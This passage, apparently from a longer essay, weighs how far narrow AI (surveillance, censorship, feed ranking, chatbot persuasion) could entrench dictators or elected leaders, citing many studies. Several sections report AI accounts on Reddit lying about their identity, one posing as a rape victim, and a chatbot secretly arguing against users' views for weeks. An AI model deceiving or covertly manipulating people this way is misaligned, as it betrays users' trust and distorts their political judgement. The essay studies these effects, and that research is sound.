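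Governments have used this kind of power without advanced AI. In 2019 Russian authorities froze bank accounts of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation. Chinese courts keep a blacklist of people who haven't paid court-ordered debts, and have used it to block millions of purchases of plane and fast-train tickets. Democracies can do it too, as Canada showed in 2022, when banks froze more than 200 accounts linked to a protest that had blocked central Ottawa with lorries. The government had given the banks emergency powers to freeze accounts without a court order. A federal judge later ruled that the government's use of emergency powers was unreasonable.

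Financial exclusion is slower and less reliable against another state. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022 and cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging network for international payments. Russia could still print its own currency and sell oil to countries that hadn't joined the sanctions, and more than four years later it was still fighting in Ukraine.

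An ordinary person has fewer alternatives, but can still use cash or a friend's bank card. Both become less useful as a country moves to digital payments, partly because software can flag a friend who suddenly starts buying food for two. The authorities can also use payment records to see who is helping whom, so cutting off one organiser may lead them to several more.

Like mass arrests, financial exclusion harms the ruler more as the number of targets grows. If a government froze a million people's accounts, their employers couldn't pay them, their landlords wouldn't get the rent, and local shops would lose customers. Many of those affected would have had nothing to do with politics. People would also start keeping cash or foreign currency at home, which would make the next freeze less effective. A ruler who no longer needed people's work or taxes could ignore much of this damage, but narrow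 AI doesn't remove that need.

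## Propaganda and censorship: how far machines can move opinion

A ruler who still needs people's work would rather they worked willingly than out of fear. Hume thought government rests on opinion, so a machine that could change opinions at will would make cameras, drones and frozen bank accounts much less necessary. Software now influences opinion in four main ways: it ranks what people see, removes what they aren't allowed to see, runs fake accounts, and talks to people one at a time.

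### Ranking what people see

Nobody can read every post on a social network, so a program ranks them. For each post, it predicts the chance that a user will like it, reply to it, share it or report it. It multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. In code that X (formerly Twitter) published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would get 0.05 for the like and 0.135 for the reply. Weights like these favour posts that keep people busy on the site, often by starting arguments.

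An owner with political aims only has to change the scores that rank posts. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000, after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got more views than Musk's. About 80 engineers worked on the problem, which is very few for a network with hundreds of millions of users but was enough for the story to reach the press within days.

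X's ordinary ranking can also shift opinion. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users in summer 2023 to spend about seven weeks with either the ranked feed or a plain one showing the newest posts first. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had already been using the plain feed. Switching them to the ranked feed made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalties didn't measurably change.

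Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This may explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no change in political attitudes when users went from a ranked feed to an unranked one. It also means that an owner's influence could outlast the owner, because people would already have chosen whom to follow by the time a new government restored neutral ranking.

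Deliberately re-ranking social media feeds has had small effects so far. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find hostile and antidemocratic posts and move them up or down in 1,256 people's X feeds. After ten days, seeing fewer of these posts had reduced hostility towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a reduction in polarization of 0.03 standard deviations, which its researchers called small. Both projects tried to calm people down, and neither controlled what participants saw elsewhere. A state that ranked every feed in the country for ten years might have a much larger effect, but nobody has measured that.

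### Removing posts

Censorship software usually holds back suspicious posts until a human censor has checked them, and censors also delete published posts. To see how Chinese censorship works, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts submitted 1,200 posts to 100 sites and set up a site of their own, as they described in *Science* in 2014. The company that supplied their software advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. At that rate, a billion users would require 40,000 to 60,000 censors, far fewer than China's 2 million police.

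In a 2013 study, the same researchers collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites before censors could delete them, then checked which ones disappeared. Fierce criticism of officials often stayed up. Censors were much more likely to delete posts about events that could bring crowds onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government. The 2014 experiment confirmed this pattern.

False alarms matter much less in censorship than in surveillance, because officers don't have to check them. A program that wrongly deletes 1% of posts just annoys some people. Language models should further reduce the number of censors needed, because they can recognise puns and coded references that a list of banned words would miss. But somebody still has to decide what is forbidden and tell the model whenever that changes.

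Censorship can also work when people have a way around it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang, in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), gave university students in Beijing free software for reaching blocked foreign websites. About half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time reading foreign news. Some students also got small rewards for reading it. They kept reading after the rewards stopped, and became more critical of the government. So censorship had worked partly because students didn't know how much they would value the news it blocked.

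A sudden block can draw attention to itself. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users got software to bypass the block, according to William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts's *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). The same software let them reach sites that China had blocked for years. Moving an unwelcome post to the bottom of everyone's feed is harder to notice, so ranking is useful to censors too.

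### Fake accounts

Propagandists use fake accounts to make a view seem popular or to bury a subject under other posts. China did this on a huge scale before language models could write. In a 2017 paper, King, Pan and Roberts used leaked emails from one district's propaganda office to estimate that the government produced about 448 million social media posts a year. Government employees wrote nearly all the posts in the leaked emails, on top of their normal jobs. They rarely argued with critics and mostly praised the country or changed the subject, in bursts that often came when the authorities feared protests.

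A language model could now write the whole year's posts for about $45,000, if each post took 100 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) and a million tokens cost $1. The government would no longer need the employees to write, but it would still need accounts that look real and platforms that let them post. Both are easy to get at home and much harder to get abroad.

Foreign campaigns have mostly had trouble finding an audience. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

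Fake accounts did much better in a forum whose members had asked for arguments. In the covert experiment behind *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers from Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of human users, according to Linch (2026) in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. They also lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch considered the study unethical but thought the lying made it more realistic, because real propagandists would lie too. However, propagandists would rarely find an audience so willing to listen.

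### Champions and canvassers against AI

The largest measured effects come from personal conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without knowing which, and then rated the policy again. A comparison group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

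| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

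The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. *Just the Facts* (2026) similarly found that chatbots arguing against conspiracy theories were much less effective when told not to use evidence.

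Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. If people can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, they may not be able to tell whether they are being persuaded or manipulated.

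In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than voting against one's party or joining a militia.

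Chatbots were also more persuasive than standard political advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The experiments, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), tested seven models.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A company or government that controls a popular chatbot could make it argue for a policy without telling anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

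Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

A chatbot that hides its attempts to persuade probably does worse than one that argues openly, because it gets so few chances. People mostly ask chatbots about work, recipes or homework, and a hidden persuader can't keep bringing up taxes without revealing its aim. In an open conversation about a policy, a chatbot can make dozens of claims to an attentive listener. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, using an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. People have to receive a message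 before they can accept it, and most experiments pay them to receive it.

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections had to find their own audiences. Tadepalli reported that one campaign used chatbots to text voters and only 1.7% replied. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by 12.9 points, as much as people did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average shift among everyone texted would have been only about 0.2 points.

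Even that would mostly have faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children. Repeated conversations might sustain or even strengthen a change in opinion, but this study didn't test that.

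Tadepalli also argued that AI can't have moved many votes in the midterms, because Republicans accounted for about 90% of known spending on AI-generated advertisements and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The low reply rate is more convincing. Linch weighed the experiments against the lack of visible effects in the world and put AI's overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's.

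People can also learn to resist. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 British policy issues and found that people were harder to persuade on every one if they had first seen the chatbot's exact instructions. A weaker warning may not be enough. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't measurably reduce its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short lesson can help too. A democracy could require such warnings, but a dictator who ran the chatbot would have strong reason to forbid them.

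### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

In *Persuasion Tools*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that AI could seriously damage public reasoning long before general AI exists. In his account, a group gives a tool its ideology, then uses it to win converts and to strengthen its own members' belief. Groups that control the main platforms gain an advantage over the rest, and rival camps become less able to reason with each other. He thought two earlier inventions of this kind, the printing press and radio, had helped cause the Thirty Years' War and twentieth-century totalitarianism. He also thought the tools wouldn't have to be very strong, since even an effect of a few percentage points would matter across a whole society.

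Kokotajlo called all of this speculative and expected a fairly mild outcome. He thought persuasion tools would improve slowly, defences would improve too, and public reasoning would get worse without collapsing. In the essay's full title, he asked whether this might be "AI takeover without AGI or agency". He later called that part of the title a mistake, and agreed with a reader who said the argument was really about how ideologies spread, whatever the technology.

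His forecast seems accurate for society as a whole but too cautious for single conversations, where AI went from writing clumsy text to beating world champion debaters in about six years. Some evidence also goes against the idea that believers will use AI to make themselves more extreme. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested chatbots that tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's existing views. The chatbots reduced people's confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but the study found no sign that they could increase it. People who deliberately used such a tool every day for years might respond differently.

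### Agreement and loyalty

A ruler needs more than agreement about one policy. A soldier may come to support a new tax after 14 minutes with a chatbot and still refuse to fire on his neighbours. In the X experiment, opinions about current events changed but party loyalty didn't. The University of St.Gallen's summary suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

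Support for candidates also seems harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. This was a larger effect than typical political advertising has, but about a third of what Hackenburg and colleagues found for policies, though the two studies differed in other ways.

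Propaganda can be useful to a ruler even when nobody believes it. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Haifeng Huang found that Chinese students who knew more of the government's propaganda were more likely to think the government was strong, but were no more satisfied with it. A state shows people how much it controls when it can fill every screen with a message they privately laugh at. The fear this creates lasts only while the state looks strong, so it is a poor substitute for loyalty in a crisis.

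### Persuasion without competition

In all these experiments, participants could hear the other side afterwards. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found across four experiments with 3,996 Americans that models could increase belief in a conspiracy theory as well as reduce it, but that a later correction reversed the increase. A censor who blocked the correction might make the false belief last longer.

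From 1929, Germany's Weimar government used radio to broadcast news that supported it and kept the Nazis off the air. Maja Adena and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) that this slowed the growth of the Nazi vote where people could receive the broadcasts. Hitler's government took over the radio in January 1933, and within five weeks the effect had reversed. Even with a monopoly on radio, Nazi propaganda worked best where antisemitism was already common, and it backfired where antisemitism had historically been rare.

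Competition between persuaders may not be enough protection if they all use the same AI model. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that the companies supplying the best models could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. Such control can also benefit the public. GPT-5.2, one of the models Costello and colleagues tested, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. But a company can also use this control to make its model refuse to criticise a president.

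A government that controls chatbots, feeds and news could keep people from learning that life is better elsewhere. Hume thought governments were secured partly by people's belief that they could not easily get a better one, and this control would support that belief. The control would work less well on things people can see for themselves, such as food prices or a son who doesn't come back from a war. Amodei expects far more powerful propaganda from future models that know each person over months or years, but no experiment has yet shown an effect of that size.

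### Keeping opponents from finding each other

Obedience depends partly on what people think others believe. A ruler whom most people dislike can therefore stay in power by keeping them from finding out how many others feel the same or when those others plan to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain why.

Suppose 100 people want to protest. One will go alone, another will go after seeing one protester, another after seeing two, and so on up to someone who needs to see 99. Each arrival brings out the next person, so all 100 end up on the street. Now suppose censors delete enough videos that people can see only half of the protesters, rounded down. The person willing to go alone still goes, but the one who needed to see one protester sees none and stays at home. Only one person protests, although nobody's opinion of the ruler has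 changed.

This would explain why Chinese censors tolerated so much criticism and deleted news of gatherings. Evidence from Russia is similar. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a Russian social network, during the protests over the disputed 2011 election (*Social Media and Protest Participation*, 2020). A 10% increase in the number of VK users in a city raised the number of protesters by 19%. Yet support for the government was, if anything, higher where more people used VK. The network seems to have helped people organise without making them like the government less.

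People don't always behave as they do in Granovetter's example. Before a march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their classmates planned to go. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go, apparently because they felt less needed. In that case, hiding the expected turnout would have helped the organisers. But the march was a fairly safe, regular event, and people may care more about safety in numbers when the police might shoot.

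Censors can also be too slow. In November 2022, videos about a deadly fire in a locked-down apartment block in Ürümqi spread before Chinese censors could remove them, and protests against the lockdowns followed within days. A government that loses control of what people see can shut down the internet, as Iran did for about a week in November 2019, but this also disrupts banks, shops and the government's own offices.

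Even so, narrow AI seems more useful to a ruler for preventing coordination than for changing minds. A censor needs to delay or hide news of a protest for only a few hours, while a propagandist has to hold people's attention and then persuade them again when the effect fades. To censor, the ruler needs some engineers and tens of thousands of censors, most of whom never meet the people they silence. Censorship does much less against a plot among a dozen generals, who can find out what the others think in person.

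## How rulers lose power, and which of these dangers the tools remove

Dictators have usually had more to fear from plots among their colleagues than from crowds. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost office outside the normal rules between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them were removed.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
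| --- | --- | --- |
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count leaves out rulers who died naturally or who left office through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. Svolik called any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so he counts the removal of Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964. A tool that prevented every uprising and ended all public pressure for democracy would have prevented the removal of only about a fifth of these rulers.

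A dictator can also fall without the dictatorship ending. After Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak took over and the same group stayed in charge. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

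Tools of repression can outlast the ruler who bought them. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, they captured devices that American forces had used to identify Afghans by their eyes and fingerprints. If a revolution in a country full of cameras brings another dictator to power, he might inherit a surveillance system that already works.

Coups have become rarer since the Cold War. According to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, they brought down about a third of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. Of the 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, ten fell to protests and 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the decline in coups partly to the changed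 aims of Western powers, and note that military regimes shrank from 38% of autocracies to less than 10%. Tools for controlling the public are therefore probably more useful to a dictator now than Svolik's totals suggest.

### Do regimes with digital tools last longer?

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that the tools remove some of the dangers rulers face. It combines experts' ratings of how much each government monitored, censored and shut down social media, filtered or shut down the internet, and promoted social networks it controlled. Governments can do much of this without AI.

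When a regime's score rose by one unit, a fairly large change, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a typical 58%. The results for survival were weaker. A regime had a 3.7% chance of collapsing in any given year, and a regime that scored one unit higher than another had a chance about 1.3 percentage points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant under other common methods. When a regime increased its own digital repression, the estimated effect on its survival was close to zero.

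Comparing regimes can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of already having a strong party and a large police force. China's government censors heavily and has lasted a long time, but it might have lasted without the censorship. The typical dictatorship's time in power rose from about ten years before 2000 to nearly 25 since then, but military regimes, which tend to be short-lived, became rarer, and that alone would have raised the average.

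Even if the tools accounted for all 1.3 points, the regime would be far from permanent. The table assumes a constant annual risk of collapse.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Average life | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.7% (typical) | 27 years | 15% | 2% |
| 2.4% (one unit more digital repression) | 42 years | 30% | 9% |
| 1.3% (no protest or election ever succeeds) | 77 years | 52% | 27% |
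| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | 90% |

For the third row, I removed the 29 of the 44 regimes that fell to protests or elections, and reduced the yearly risk in proportion. This overstates the tools' effect, because some of the regimes they saved would soon have fallen in another way. A ruler has to deal with nearly every danger at once to make a dictatorship close to permanent.

### Uprisings

Narrow AI helps rulers most against uprisings, because each tool makes up for weaknesses in the others. Surveillance finds known organisers but misses people who have never protested. If some of those people start a march, censors can delay the news while cameras record who came, and police can visit the marchers at home the following week. Drones can break up any crowd that still forms.

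Cambodia shows how this might work, although its government used fairly simple tools. After thousands of people protested against a fraudulent election in 2013, one internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook, a province closed more than 40 internet cafés, and the government set up a unit to watch for opposition online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the police had also used a lot of force, and in 2017 a court dissolved the main opposition party, so the tools can't account for the whole decline.

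Frantz and her colleagues found that autocracies that increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and political killings. A likely reason, as in Xu's theory, is that monitoring makes opponents easier to identify.

The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 because a crowd he had called together turned against him. After riots in Timișoara, his government organised a rally in Bucharest so that he could condemn them. Roughly 100,000 people came, and many began demanding that he resign, which censorship couldn't have hidden from the others in the square. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square, but as protests spread the army stopped using force. Within days he was tried and shot.

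A weak state may also get little from its tools. Steven Feldstein argued in *Digital Technology's Evolving Role in Politics, Protest and Repression* (U.S. Institute of Peace, 2021) that digital repression can transform control in countries with capable security services, such as China and Russia. He argued that it does less in countries such as Bangladesh, which lack disciplined forces and people trained to act on the information surveillance collects. In 2024 Bangladesh's government shut down the internet and police killed hundreds of protesters, but Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina had to flee after the army declined to suppress the final march.

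### Coups, and the insiders who run the tools

Surveillance may work better against insiders than against the public, because there are far fewer insiders. The program in the earlier example raised half a million false alarms. If a ruler used it on 5,000 generals, ministers and senior officials, it would wrongly flag about 50, few enough for him to have them all followed.

Svolik's theory of how dictators escape their allies' control suggests why this could matter so much. A new ruler usually shares power with people who could remove him. He takes a little more power for himself, perhaps by sacking a minister or taking over an agency. His allies could rebel, but they don't know exactly what he is doing or whether a rebellion would work, so they may let it pass. After several such steps, he may be too strong for them to stop. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat, and found that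 established autocrats usually lose power for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke.

A ruler could make each of these steps safer by monitoring his allies' phones and movements. But automation can also help plotters by reducing the number of people they need. Suppose a coup needs 12 people, and each has a 5% chance of giving it away. If these chances are independent, the plot has a 54% chance of staying secret. If surveillance raises each person's chance of giving it away to 20%, the plot's chance of staying secret falls to 7%. But if the army relies on machines and four people are enough to take control of them, that chance is 41% even under the better surveillance. It could be much higher if one of the four runs the surveillance system.

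In 1979 two South Korean security chiefs turned on their superiors within two months. Kim Jae-gyu, who ran the national intelligence agency, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner in October. In December Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the army's security command and was investigating the killing, arrested the army's chief of staff and took control of the military. He became president the following year.

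A ruler can try to prevent this by having two agencies watch each other, and software makes it easier to record who searched for what. But somebody still has to read those records, and the ruler can't check every alert and every change to the code himself. Other leaders may also turn on a security chief who gets too strong. After Stalin died in 1953, Lavrentiy Beria controlled the Soviet secret police, and the other leaders feared him enough to have army officers arrest him.

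### Succession

Surveillance can't stop a ruler from dying. Rush, in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, argued that every personal dictatorship will one day face a succession crisis, and that the prospect of this crisis influences politics long before it happens. A ruler who names no heir invites a fight over the succession, but if he names one, ambitious officials may start working for the heir instead.

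Most regimes survive a ruler's death. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that of 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, 92% left a regime that stayed in power. So the larger danger to a ruler's system may be a successor who wants to run the country differently.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is the main weakness of totalitarian rule, in which the state tries to control nearly every part of life. In an Econlib contributor's summary of his view, Soviet leaders after Stalin lost their nerve, ending with Mikhail Gorbachev. Caplan argued in an extract on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states must learn from freer countries to avoid falling behind, but that this shows future leaders how much better life is elsewhere. He therefore considered any technology that solves the problem of succession a great danger.

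Narrow AI solves only part of that problem. Hafez al-Assad spent his last years removing people who might challenge his son Bashar, an eye doctor, for the presidency of Syria. Software could have helped him find them faster. It could also monitor a young heir's friends and reading for signs of sympathy with reform. But the most promising candidates would learn to hide such sympathies, and a reformer who took over would control the cameras and drones as fully as his predecessor did, so he could order the police to stop using them.

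### Economic failure and bad information

Economic crises threaten dictatorships more than some older research suggested. Geddes and colleagues pointed out that studies that counted only transitions to democracy missed the dictatorships that fell during a crisis and gave way to another dictatorship. A ruler without money also can't pay soldiers. In December 2024, with rebels advancing on Damascus, Bashar al-Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, but his army collapsed within days.

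Better software can help a government collect taxes and notice shortages early, but it won't make up for a failed harvest or an oil price crash. Some tools harm the economy. In an excerpt published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Feldstein described a "dictator's digital dilemma" in which rulers want the growth and information that a digital society provides but fear losing political control. The Alliance for Securing Democracy argues that reliance on information technology will become a weak point for authoritarian governments. Internet shutdowns, for instance, do more damage as more business moves online.

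A ruler who frightens people may also stop hearing the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward in 1958, officials afraid of missing their targets reported harvests far above the real ones. The government took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

Narrow AI can help with this when a machine can measure the fact. Software can estimate a harvest from satellite images without relying on officials' reports. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) compared countries' reported growth with their brightness at night and estimated that autocracies exaggerate yearly growth by up to 35%. A dictator could make the same comparison for each of his provinces.

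A ruler will find it much harder to measure what people think. Censorship by itself hides little from him, because officials can read a post before they delete it. Research cited by Frantz and her colleagues found that China often leaves up complaints about local corruption, which helps the leadership check on local officials. Punishment hides more, because people who know that a complaint can lead to arrest stop writing complaints, and a program trained on what they do write will count frightened people as satisfied.

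Generals have even more reason than the public to hide their views, since they have the most to lose by being honest. Software might detect that two of them keep meeting, but the ruler would still have to guess whether they are plotting or just socializing. If he arrests innocent generals, he gives the others a new reason to plot.

### Foreign defeat and lost elections

Foreign intervention removed only 16 of Svolik's 303 leaders, but it can end a regime that has complete control at home. Cheap autonomous drones should help a dictator inflict heavy losses on an invader, unless the invader has better ones. Surveillance at home won't help against a stronger army. A national camera network may even become a target, because an enemy that gets into it can see where the ruler's guards and officials go.

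Elections are a greater danger to dictators who hold them. Propaganda can win over a few voters, censors can hide scandals, and payment records show who funds the opposition. Together these might be enough to win a close race. If they aren't, the ruler can falsify the result, but he then needs election officials to lie and police to face the protests. Gambia's ruler, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election in December 2016 after 22 years in power. He refused to leave office, and neighbouring countries sent troops to force him out. Better surveillance might have helped him before the vote, but it would not have stopped those troops.

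### A dictatorship that adds every tool

A hypothetical one-party state has 50 million adults, 70,000 police officers and a 75-year-old ruler. It also has good cameras, censorship software, 100,000 drones and a profitable trading program. After a bad harvest, food prices double.

Suppose 1% of adults, or 500,000 people, join strikes and protests, and each case takes an officer ten hours, as in the surveillance example. If all the protests happened in one week, the police would need 125,000 officers working 40 hours each, far more than they have. Spread over a year, the same cases would take about 2,800 officers. Censorship can therefore greatly reduce the number of officers needed, because if people in one town don't hear about the protest in the next, the police can deal with the towns one at a time.

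Money is harder to find. The trading program earns about $1.1 billion a year, enough to pay bonuses to the drone crews. A food subsidy of $1 a day for every adult would cost about $18 billion a year, so the program would cover only about three weeks of it. The ruler could let people go hungry and rely on force, but some of the hungry would be relatives of police officers and drone mechanics.

If the ruler gets through the crisis, he will probably be safer from the public than any earlier dictator in his position. He will also depend more on a few people, including the head of surveillance and whoever controls access to the drones. When he dies, they will have to agree on a successor or fight over one. The most likely result is another dictator from the same party, who may keep the system, use it against his predecessor's friends, or relax it.

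### An elected leader who uses them to stay

An elected leader starts with weaker control over the police and army, but can legally give many of the orders. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which covers 1945 to 2024, found that leaders who extend their rule by manipulating the existing system tend to last longer than those who take power in a coup. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found that digital tools were associated with a higher risk of democratic decline in fragile democracies. This is again a correlation, but Moscow's metro payment system shows how easily a government can use an ordinary tool against its opponents.

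A leader could begin with tax records. Suppose a country has 3,000 judges, editors and opposition politicians, and 5% have made real mistakes on their tax returns. A program that finds all 150 of these people lets the leader choose whom to prosecute. If he ignores his friends and investigates his critics, the courts can't easily dismiss the cases, because the mistakes are real. Even a judge who is later cleared may spend a year suspended from work.

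In 2004 a supporter of Venezuela's elected president, Hugo Chávez, published the names of people who had signed petitions for a vote to remove him. Officials and employers could soon look up people's political loyalties in a program called Maisanta. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues found in *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011) that people listed as opponents earned about 5% less afterwards and were 1.3 percentage points less likely to have a job. Machine learning could extend such a list to people who never signed anything, by guessing their views from their friends and purchases. Although some guesses would be wrong, people would still have a reason to avoid friends who might get them listed.

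These methods make elections less fair, but they don't always decide the result. Poland's Law and Justice government disciplined independent judges and controlled public television. In 2019 the opposition's campaign chief had his phone hacked with Pegasus spyware, and state television broadcast altered versions of his messages. The government won that year's election but lost its majority in 2023, when 74% of voters turned out.

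An elected leader who expects to lose may need people to break the law openly. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. The police chief later testified that the head of military counterintelligence had asked him to track the phones of about 15 people, including leading politicians, and that he hadn't done it. Members of parliament got into the building and voted to end martial law within three hours. If counterintelligence officers had been able to track phones themselves, they would have depended less on the police chief, but the soldiers sent to parliament would still have had to decide how much force to use.

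The elected leader seems more worrying to me. The dictatorship had a censor and a loyal police force, so the tools improved what it could already do. In a democracy, the tools can help a leader weaken the courts and press before most people realise that he won't allow a fair election.

### Could such rule become permanent?

Some writers on AI risk think totalitarianism is the main danger from narrow AI and that economic inequality alone is much less likely to become permanent. Enslaved people, women and colonised peoples began with little power, yet moral pressure from the public helped change how elites treated them, sometimes at great cost. The poor can also push for a share of the wealth as long as they can vote and the courts work. I find this persuasive for a country that keeps its rule of law, but great wealth can help an elected leader dismantle it.

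Amodei raised the possibility that a government with powerful AI could take over other countries using only surveillance and propaganda, without any moment clear enough to justify a nuclear response. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work by itself for weeks and running in millions of copies. He imagined it breaking into almost any computer, reading the world's communications and listing everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. The gradual part of his scenario fits the elected leader well, but today's narrow systems are far less capable at both surveillance and persuasion.

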